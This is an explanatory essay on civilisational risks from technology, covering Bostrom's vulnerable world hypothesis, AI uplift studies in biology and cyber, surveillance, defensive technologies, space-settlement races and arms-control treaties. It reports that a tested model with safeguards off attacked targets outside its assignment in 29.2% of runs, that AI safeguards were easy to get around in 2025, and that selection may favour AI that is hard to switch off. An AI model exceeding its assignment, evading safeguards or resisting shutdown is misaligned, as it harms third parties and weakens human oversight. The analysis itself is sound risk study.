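In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't un-invent it. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set one off with household materials. To get his colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to explain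 the danger, which would have spread the secret. Such secrets are hard to keep even if nearly everyone is responsible. If 100 laboratories know a secret and each has a 2% chance of publishing it, there is an 87% chance that at least one laboratory does.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall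 in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability, each with an imaginary example:

| Example | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|
| **Easy nukes** | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it |
| **Safe first strike** | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do |
| **Worse global warming** | Millions of people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster |
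| **Surprising strangelets** | A physics experiment destroys the planet by accident |

States that could disarm one another would be in a version of "safe first strike", and countries whose power stations together overheated the planet would be in a version of "worse global warming". Ordinary self-interest would cause the disaster in both cases, whereas in "easy nukes" it would take only a few people who wanted to cause one.

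### How many people could do it

Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is therefore about 63%.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
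|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 0.1% | 1% |
| **10,000** | 1% | 10% |
| **100,000** | 10% | 63% |
| **1,000,000** | 63% | over 99.99% |

Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough in the last case. If police stopped 99% of attacks, the yearly risk would fall to about 1%, but the risk over a century would still be 63%. To reduce the risk over a century to 1%, they would have to stop 99.99% of attacks.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause a disaster and impossible to deter, but such a person may not be able to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried for years to make biological weapons and apparently killed nobody with them. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The cult's failures suggest that the skill needed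 to make these weapons has protected people at least as much as the small number of people who want to kill on that scale.

Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause such a disaster would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and if one attacker is enough, halving the number of willing attackers could still leave far too many.

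### When better tools help the defender

AI could also help the people trying to stop these attacks. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of its models, both sides search a computer system for undiscovered flaws. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed.

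Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the attacker has, on average, *A* × (1 − *D*/100) usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|
| **10** | 9 |
| **30** | 21 |
| **50** | 25 |
| **80** | 16 |
| **99** | about 1 |
| **100** | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker when both sides search very little, because they mostly find different flaws, and help the defender once each side finds more than half. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and in this example the defender has to find 99 of the 100 before the attacker can expect to have fewer than one that the defender missed.

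The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice programmers add them all the time, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. But if both sides used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

More investment doesn't always end up favouring defence. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and one side builds ten missiles while the other builds ten interceptors, about two missiles will get through. With 100 of each, about 20 will. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path to it, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

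They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests why biology could be harder to defend than software. In the software model, a defender who finds a flaw can remove it. A company can send one patch to a billion computers, but no one can update human bodies that way. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but the public didn't start getting a fully tested vaccine until that December, in Britain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting about approving the same vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead.

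The paper predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields where people can make progress through reasoning or simulation, such as computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow, as in drug development. Scientists might therefore design a vaccine in hours but still need months to show that it is safe.

A patch protects software only if people install it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Still, a hospital can restore its computers from backups, so damage to software is easier to reverse than harm to patients.

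### What AI has added so far

The best direct evidence about biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of their safeguards turned off.

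AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the main sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and they got further at almost every intermediate step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

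So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The task was also easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, since the trial provided a working laboratory and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone.

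AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people.

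Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the practical skill. If 10,000 people could already cause a biological catastrophe, and AI multiplied that number by 1.4, the yearly risk in the earlier example would rise from about 1% to 1.4%. If AI multiplied it by 2.6, the risk would rise to 2.6%. These figures are crude, because success at a classroom-sized task isn't the same as being able to cause a catastrophe. Robots that did the laboratory work could also make the missing skill unnecessary.

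AI models have improved much since those studies. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its Mythos 5 model. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns attackers with money and staff more than lone novices.

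The evidence on computer security is more worrying. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" that the newest models did better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend had predicted. In September The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, through their software suppliers, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An aligned model wouldn't attack those targets on its own initiative, but its user could tell it to.

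### Repeated catastrophe

The world could keep having disasters. A government could restrict a dangerous technology at home, but its people would still be exposed to attackers in other countries, and its companies might lose business to competitors in countries with looser rules. Every government might prefer strict rules in all countries and still have little reason to adopt them first.

A disaster wouldn't necessarily end the danger. In Bostrom's story about nuclear weapons that are easy to make, people flee the cities and governments try to confiscate ordinary materials. In the worst version, the attacks stop only when society is too poor to make the weapons. They can start again once people have rebuilt enough industry, because survivors remember how the weapons worked or rediscover it later.

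A less extreme version might last longer. If a man-made pandemic killed 50 million people every 20 years, the economy could recover each time, and the technology behind the attacks would recover with it. However, governments would probably agree to much stricter controls after the first few pandemics.

### Permanent surveillance

Bostrom considers universal surveillance in more detail than any other control. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. At today's population that is about $1.2 trillion a year.

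Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,300 people worldwide, is plotting an attack, and the system catches them all. If it also wrongly accuses one innocent person in 10,000 each year, that is 830,000 people, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, locking up 100 innocent people to stop one attacker would probably have strong public support.

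Surveillance would be hard to end because no government could safely turn off its system while its citizens could still build the weapon. Other countries would also object if it tried, since an attack planned in one country could kill people anywhere. The system would also help rulers find their opponents early enough to prevent a revolt, so people might be safe from pandemics for centuries but never again be able to change their government.

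Bostrom doesn't claim that the benefits of surveillance would outweigh this drawback. He argues that a surveillance system could take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so governments might have to build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve any use of it. That would help against one corrupt official, but much less against a government that controlled all the groups. He also argues that building a careful system in calm times could prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He may be right, but a government that panicked later could use the careful system too.

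### Building defences first

A third possibility is to make attacks less harmful before many people can carry them out. Bostrom has long argued for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants more work on technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as secure software, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

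Some of these defences, such as respirators and cleaner air, would work against new diseases. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others. If these defences reduced transmission by 90%, each would infect 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. If they reduced it by half, each would infect 2.5 others, and the outbreak would keep growing. They could therefore stop an outbreak before anyone had a vaccine, but only if enough people used them properly.

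The equipment is fairly cheap. Reusable respirators for all 8.3 billion people, at about $30 each, would cost roughly $250 billion, or 0.2% of one year's world output. Cleaning the air in shared buildings would cost more. If it cost $100 per person, the total would be $830 billion, still less than one year of Bostrom's surveillance system. Cleaner air might also prevent colds and flu, so people would have a reason to pay for it even without an attack.

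How well air cleaning works in daily life is less certain. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that a type of ultraviolet lamp reduced live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. But when Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, they found no significant fall in respiratory infections in their main analysis. As with AI in the laboratory, results from a controlled test may not carry over to places where people's behaviour isn't controlled.

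Defences might also arrive too late, even when they are affordable. The American government used up much of its mask stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't refilled it when COVID-19 arrived. A politician who spends $10 billion on respirators that stay in a warehouse for 20 years gets little credit. Respirators would also be useless against a cyberattack or a swarm of armed drones. Bostrom adds that putting protective technology first won't solve the problem if good defences are much harder to develop than the weapons, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

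A country can protect its own people without waiting for anyone else to agree. A respirator protects its wearer whatever other governments do, so defences like this are easier to start than a treaty or a surveillance system, which has gaps if one state refuses to take part. Defences could frighten a rival that suspected the country that has them of planning to release a disease itself, though sharing the equipment would make that suspicion less plausible.

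How much the defences achieve depends on how many people can attack. If they prevented 90% of attacks from becoming catastrophes, the yearly risk in the earlier example would fall from 1% to 0.1% with 10,000 people able to attack. With a million, it would fall from 63% to about 10%, which still means a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over a decade. Defences would therefore work much better alongside measures that keep the number of capable people small. Bostrom's suggestions include background checks for people in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. These measures would restrict some biologists without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

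### Obedient AI and AI that refuses

AI that always obeys its user would make it harder to keep the number of people able to carry out a mass-casualty attack small. An attacker would no longer need helpers who might back out or go to the police. Other people could use their own obedient AI to look for signs of an attack or design treatments, but these defenses would have to succeed nearly every time, and treatments would still need safety trials and manufacturing.

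AI that refuses to help with such weapons would remove that advantage. An aligned AI, as defined here, can refuse a user, because the company that operates it may intend it to. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Restricting access gives some defenders a head start but leaves a small hospital with less help than a large software company.

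In 2025, at least, existing safeguards were easy to get around. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could have dangerous uses. Stricter refusals would annoy medical researchers with legitimate questions, and some would switch to a competitor whose AI answered. AI companies would therefore be tempted to cut this precaution too.

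Refusals also have to be nearly universal. If 99% of AI systems refused, an attacker would look for one of the remaining 1%. Anyone who can download and run a model can also retrain it to stop refusing. A company could also have its AI report suspicious users to the police, but then hundreds of millions of people would be confiding in a system that might report them. This would create part of Bostrom's surveillance system, though without the wearable devices.

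## The settlement of space and competition between values

Settling other planets might help protect humanity from small groups with terrible weapons by putting some people beyond any single attacker's reach. But it would also open up vast unclaimed territory. The Sun gives off more than 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If rival owners all had obedient AI that could build and fly spacecraft, each would have reason to claim as much as possible before the others did.

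### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlement spreading from star to star. Small spacecraft, which Hanson calls seeds, land at an "oasis", such as a star and its planets. Each seed grows into a colony, which builds and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.

A colony that waits longer before launching can build more seeds, but it loses time. Suppose one colony builds 1,000 seeds in 20 years. Each flight covers 10 light years and takes another 20 years, and 99% of the seeds break down or hit something on the way. Ten survive, and the settlers advance 10 light years every 40 years. Another colony launches 100 seeds after only 10 years. Just one survives, but these settlers advance 10 light years every 30 years. After 1,200 years the patient settlers have travelled 300 light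 years and the hasty ones 400, so the hasty ones reach every new oasis first.

Settlers may start with all kinds of values, but eventually only those moving at the highest speed they can sustain will still be at the frontier, which Hanson calls a selection effect. He shows that, on average, only one seed from each frontier colony survives to found another. If fewer survived, the settlers would die out, and if two survived, some settlers could leave a little earlier, pull ahead and still maintain their numbers.

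Frontier colonies would therefore lose nearly everything they launched, and would pay a lot for tougher seeds. If the danger is the same along the whole route and one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, then about one in a million seeds twice as tough would survive. So the colonies would pay up to a million times as much for each tougher seed.

Hanson compares the race to settle space to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the thick trunks, though he doesn't calculate what share of all resources it would consume. Settlers in a hurry would use whatever let them grow quickly, such as asteroids with useful metals and plenty of sunlight, and ignore anything that took too long to exploit. Those who fell behind would probably keep their ancestors' priorities and try to catch up instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation.

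This leaves some hope for slower settlers with other values, who could use what the first wave ignored, though Hanson says he hasn't analysed them much. At 79% of the first wave's speed, these settlers would reach about half as much space in the same time.

The model also assumes that colonies act separately. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that settlers' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Some might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, and others might try to disturb them very little.

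### How much a contest can waste

Rivals can waste most of a prize even without generations of selection. In a standard economic model of contests, which is much simpler than Hanson's model, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If two rivals compete for a prize worth 100 and one spends 25, the other does best by spending 25 too. It then has a 50% chance of winning and an expected gain of 25 after subtracting its spending. Its expected gain would be about 24.4 if it spent 20 and about 24.5 if it spent 30.

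The two rivals together use up half the prize's value competing for it. In general, *n* equal rivals use up (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **5** | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| **10** | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| **100** | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

If ten rivals drew lots instead, each would expect to gain 10, which is ten times as much. As in the arms race between two states, aligned AI advisers alone wouldn't be enough to bring about such an agreement. This model of the contest leaves out travel and growth, and assumes the spending has no other use. Better engines might be valuable after the race, which would reduce the waste.

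There would be plenty of time to negotiate, and the only reason to hurry would be that someone else might go first. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but it removes only about one in several billion of the reachable ones each year. If everyone agreed to wait 1,000 years before launching anything, they would lose less than a millionth of the total.

### When selection can change values

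Competition might also change what the competitors care about. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how evolution could continue to produce complex, intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people value. In one scenario, human minds running on computers replace parts of themselves with standard software that works better, until nobody conscious remains. In another, the most successful minds do nothing but work. Humour, art and play may have helped our ancestors attract mates and allies, but an employer who could copy one worker a million times might choose a worker with no desire for leisure.

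In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applies evolutionary theory to AI. Companies build different systems, base new ones on those that did well and drop the rest. An AI that is hard to switch off, or that people can't do without, will tend to stay in use and influence later designs. Hendrycks argues that this process will favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI that spreads at people's expense, whether or not it has selfish feelings. Even if every system obeyed its owner, the process could still favour those with the most ruthless owners.

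But people choose which systems to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs partly by keeping the friendlier ones, and customers may abandon an AI that harms them. Hendrycks's argument is more convincing when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, for example if a company bought an AI that was good at misleading regulators.

Selection works only if competitors differ, pass on their differences and grow at different rates as a result. It also needs enough time before the resources run out. Suppose 99.9% of settlers devote some of their resources to art and therefore grow 1% less per generation than the other 0.1%, who have no interest in it. After ten generations, the settlers uninterested in art make up only 0.11% of the total. They reach half after about 690 generations.

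Space settlement might not involve that many generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send probes to all the stars in its galaxy. *Space races* contrasts this with Hanson's model, in which settlers make short hops and selection acts over many generations. However, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan isn't designed for speed, and *Space races* notes that competing settlers might choose a different plan.

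Values might also change much less from one generation to the next than they do in living things. If a probe stores three copies of its goals, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, a majority vote of the copies will get a given bit wrong about three times in a trillion. This protects the wording of a goal, but a mind that keeps learning for a million years might come to interpret the same words differently.

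### Competition as a source of good values

Humans are products of fierce competition, and they care about friendship and fairness. Millidge (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that competition produced this concern, because a group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection holds such groups together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity helps them find better ways to live. Many other animals have similar drives, so AI systems competing with one another might develop them too.

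Competition doesn't always produce a single winner either. A great many species of plankton coexist, even though they live in much the same water and need much the same things. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge compares this to people forming a coalition against anyone who becomes too powerful.

Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The competitors must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from trade, communicate, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They must also be unable to work out every occasion on which cheating would benefit them, because rules like "don't steal" are useful shortcuts for minds with that limitation. He acknowledges that advanced AI might not meet all these conditions.

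Distance would make some of the conditions for cooperation harder to meet. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a question and its answer would take about 5 million years. Settlers there could cheat for millions of years before anyone here found out. Cooperation seems more likely to survive within a solar system, where messages take hours, than between galaxies.

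A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong copy of the talk, objects that a sufficiently strategic AI could work out when to cooperate without valuing cooperation. Such an AI might trade reliably without caring about its partners, and it might not cooperate with people who had nothing to offer it. Humans, for example, cooperate well enough to run worldwide supply chains, but they still kill tens of billions of chickens each year.

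### Rivals who want the race itself

Carlsmith's locusts are the extreme case of this kind of selection. They reach a new galaxy and burn most of it to get to the next one perhaps 1% faster. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would be very reluctant to do this, because it would have less material for paperclips, so it would gladly join an agreement for everyone to slow down.

A locust would refuse, like the state in the earlier example that wanted weapons for their own sake. Better communication or a more trustworthy inspector can't change this, since the locust isn't racing out of fear or mistrust.

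The locust might still accept a border if a war would leave it with less to consume. That would protect everyone else's territory, but the locust would go on burning its own, and anything valuable that might have existed there would be lost.

Carlsmith admits that he chose locusts because they are a particularly hard case, and that competition might never produce them. He worries more generally that valuing growth for its own sake gives a slight advantage, so a civilisation could become more locust-like by small steps. A company that forgot why it wanted to grow would be an early example.

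He also thinks the result could be better than it sounds. Locusts would need to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and they might be conscious. Their civilisations might be as varied as a rainforest. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly lead to a terrible future, and that the best futures would require enforced limits on competition.

### Whether good values would slow anyone down

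No locust could travel faster than light, however much it burned. The energy needed to reach a given speed also rises steeply as the speed approaches that limit:

| Share of light speed | Energy given to a one-tonne probe, as time at today's world energy use | Time to travel 100 light years |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 8 days | 200 years |
| **90%** | 67 days | 111 years |
| **99%** | 10 months | 101 years |
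| **99.9%** | 3 years | 100.1 years |

These figures leave out losses at launch and the fuel needed to slow down on arrival. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and saves about 11 months. But if the first to arrive takes everything, saving 11 months could justify the extra energy.

Expansion could use few resources compared with what it would gain. The Sun gives off enough energy in less than two millionths of a second to accelerate one tonne to 99% of light speed. About 4 billion galaxies may be within reach at that speed. If no energy were lost, sending a one-tonne probe to each would take a little over an hour and a half of the Sun's output. If so, settlers who stopped racing once every galaxy had an owner might have most of their resources left.

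Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 model of AI races, argues that settlers who wanted to create happy lives could expand almost as fast as locusts, then use what they had claimed once there was nowhere left to go. Their probes would have to carry instructions to do this, but Shulman suggests that the extra data might be only a billionth of what a probe already stored, and might slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days, and ordinary accidents along the way would matter far more than that delay.

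The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so this tiny handicap doesn't have room to build up. Without that limit, it would eventually be decisive.

Replying to Shulman, Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share of what remained unburned, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The settlers would also have to waste as much as the locusts wherever doing so made them usefully faster. If keeping up meant burning half of every galaxy, settlers who copied the locusts' strategy could preserve their own values and still lose half of what they wanted to use.

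Starting late is a bigger handicap than carrying instructions. Rivals launching from Earth would head for the same nearby stars, so if one spent ten years debating what to do with them, the other would arrive ten years earlier. A government that consulted its people first would be at a disadvantage even if its spacecraft were just as good.

### Attack and defence between the stars

Arriving first matters less if someone stronger can take the territory later. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, one reader estimated a chance of perhaps 80% that defence has the advantage in space. If it does, settlers could protect what they claimed with a small fraction of its resources, while locusts would have to send far more across enormous distances to take it. The commenter concluded that doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

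That calculation treats the loss as total if attack has the advantage and as zero if defence does. If locusts still claimed a tenth of the territory by arriving first when defence has the advantage, the expected loss would be 28%. The 80% is also one person's judgement. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence wins in space, and their confidence seems to surprise him.

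Physics gives both attackers and defenders some advantages. A one-tonne projectile at 99% of light speed would carry as much energy as about 130,000 one-megaton bombs. If someone fired it from 100 light years away, the light from the launch would arrive only about a year before the projectile. A planet couldn't move out of the way, but a small space habitat could, because changing its speed by one metre per second would put it about 31,500 km from its expected position a year later. To hit it, the projectile would have to correct its course while travelling at almost the speed of light.

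The commenter accepted that the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge attacks, so good defence would require less efficient ones. Some weapons might also destroy territory without capturing it. The commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that someone could cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so strong borders would not protect against a settler willing to start it.

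In a Nautilus article, the philosopher Torres argues that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, which suggest that scattered settlers could become very different from one another and have no common authority to keep the peace. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this view "largely flawed" and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Neither side can cite a real interstellar conflict as evidence, and we can't determine from the known laws of physics which weapons a very advanced civilisation could build or what its members would want.

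### Why first claims could be permanent

The first probe to reach a star could become very hard to remove. If one tonne of machinery doubled every year, after 61 years it would weigh about as much as our asteroid belt. A rival arriving a century late would have to overcome an entire industrial system with only what it had carried across space. On Earth, other countries can catch up when a leader runs out of room to grow, but in space the leader might already own everything latecomers would need to do so.

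A launch would also be hard to reverse. If people sent out a probe at 99% of light speed and changed their minds ten years later, a radio message would take 990 years to catch it, and the probe would then have to follow the new instructions. Over much longer periods, the expansion of the universe will carry most galaxies so far apart that nobody in one can ever affect another. Whoever controls a galaxy by then could keep it for as long as its resources last.

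Strong defences would make these claims more secure, however the owners used their territory. They could protect a peaceful settlement from locusts, but they could also stop anyone from rescuing people who lived under a cruel government around another star. If attack were easier, no claim would be safe, and settlers might spend much of what they had won on weapons.

Shulman notes that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders from home, so people could claim territory now and decide how to use it later. But an owner who feared losing power on Earth would have good reason to leave that instruction out.

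## Treaties, permanent authority and the difficulty of getting out

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had about nine, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect all other nuclear work, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the ones it had.

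Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days later. He wanted to start with a treaty that banned the bomb and required every country to destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Governments would work out inspections separately, and the great powers would keep their veto.

Both governments said they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but each wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs and could find a reason to keep them. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The commission endorsed the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and went on to test its own bomb in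 1949. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have rejected any plan that would have stopped it.

Negotiators can reduce this kind of risk by dividing a deal into small steps. Suppose each side loses 40 by making its full concession and gains 60 from the other's. If one side concedes everything first, the other gets 60 by walking away and only 20 by keeping its word. If they exchange a tenth at a time, the second side gets 6 by walking away after the first step and 20 by staying to the end. Cheating becomes tempting again near the end, when little is left to gain by staying, but by then neither side can lose much. Two sides that foresaw this perfectly might refuse to start, so it helps if the deal has no fixed last step. Nuclear weapons were hard to divide in this way because a country with one bomb left could still destroy a city.

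### Why one treaty held and another failed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was much easier to keep. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences to two sites each, and later to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. Each could check on the other by satellite. A national shield would have taken years to build, giving the other side time to respond. A few hidden interceptors would have been useless against thousands of warheads.

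In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to demolish the radar. The treaty survived because the radar gave the Soviet Union little advantage, and the United States could respond long before it became dangerous.

The United States withdrew legally from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. It gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. Russia objected but was too weak to reverse the decision. The treaty had lasted 30 years, about as long as both sides preferred it to having no treaty.

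Governments also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped write it, secretly built a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, partly disguised as civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

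Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was easy to hide because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon. A data centre also looks the same from outside whether it is designing medicines or missiles. The Soviet biological weapons programme did little to change the balance of power, and the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 partly because it had nuclear ones. A treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, might not survive one successful violation.

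Suppose a government that cheats on a treaty loses *L* if it is caught before it becomes too strong to punish, and gains *G* otherwise. Cheating has a positive expected gain unless the chance of being caught in time is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are both 10, inspectors need to catch half of all cheats in time. If *G* rises to 990 and *L* stays at 10, they need to catch 99%.

Slow negotiations would also be a problem. The 1972 missile treaty took two and a half years to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At that rate, technology would change as much during talks of that length as it used to in 25 years.

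### How AI could help rivals keep a promise

The Soviet government thought Baruch's inspectors would be spies. An AI inspector could be less threatening. Two governments could examine its code together, let it see everything in a data centre and allow it to report only whether the centre was following the rules. They could then erase its memory, which they couldn't do to a human inspector. But each would have to be sure that the other hadn't given the inspector a hidden loyalty, or built a data centre that the inspector didn't know about.

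In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that hacking and spying would make it very hard for either the United States or China to speed up AI research without the other finding out. Each could then respond if the other cheated, which makes cooperation easier. He also worries that one country might cheat and overtake the other before being noticed, particularly if better software alone were enough to do so. An agreement to limit power stations or chip factories would be easier to check, because they are large and take a long time to build. The United States could promise to limit how much generating capacity it adds each year, and China could match that limit.

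AI delegates could help governments find a deal. They could compare millions of possible terms and show each other military secrets in confidence. If two states were both overconfident about winning a war, their delegates could compare the evidence and agree on the real odds. However, an aligned delegate serves its own government, so it would bluff if that would get a better deal, unless both governments could verify that both delegates were honest.

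A leading country might have good reason to share. MacAskill points out that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. This is true for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich. A ruler who valued each extra galaxy as much as the last would value the two options equally, and might gamble.

The best time to make such a deal could be before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two equal rivals agree that the winner will give the loser 30% of the prize. Each will then get either 70% or 30%, instead of everything or nothing. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it no longer needs the insurance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) therefore questions the common advice to postpone long-lasting agreements until people understand the new world better. But people who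 sign early may not understand what they are giving away. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, limiting the share of future resources they can stake, and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made.

An agreement still needs a way to hold the winner to its terms. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. They would need to understand the systems well enough to verify that they would obey it. If this worked, it would solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a rising state's own army would refuse to break the agreement.

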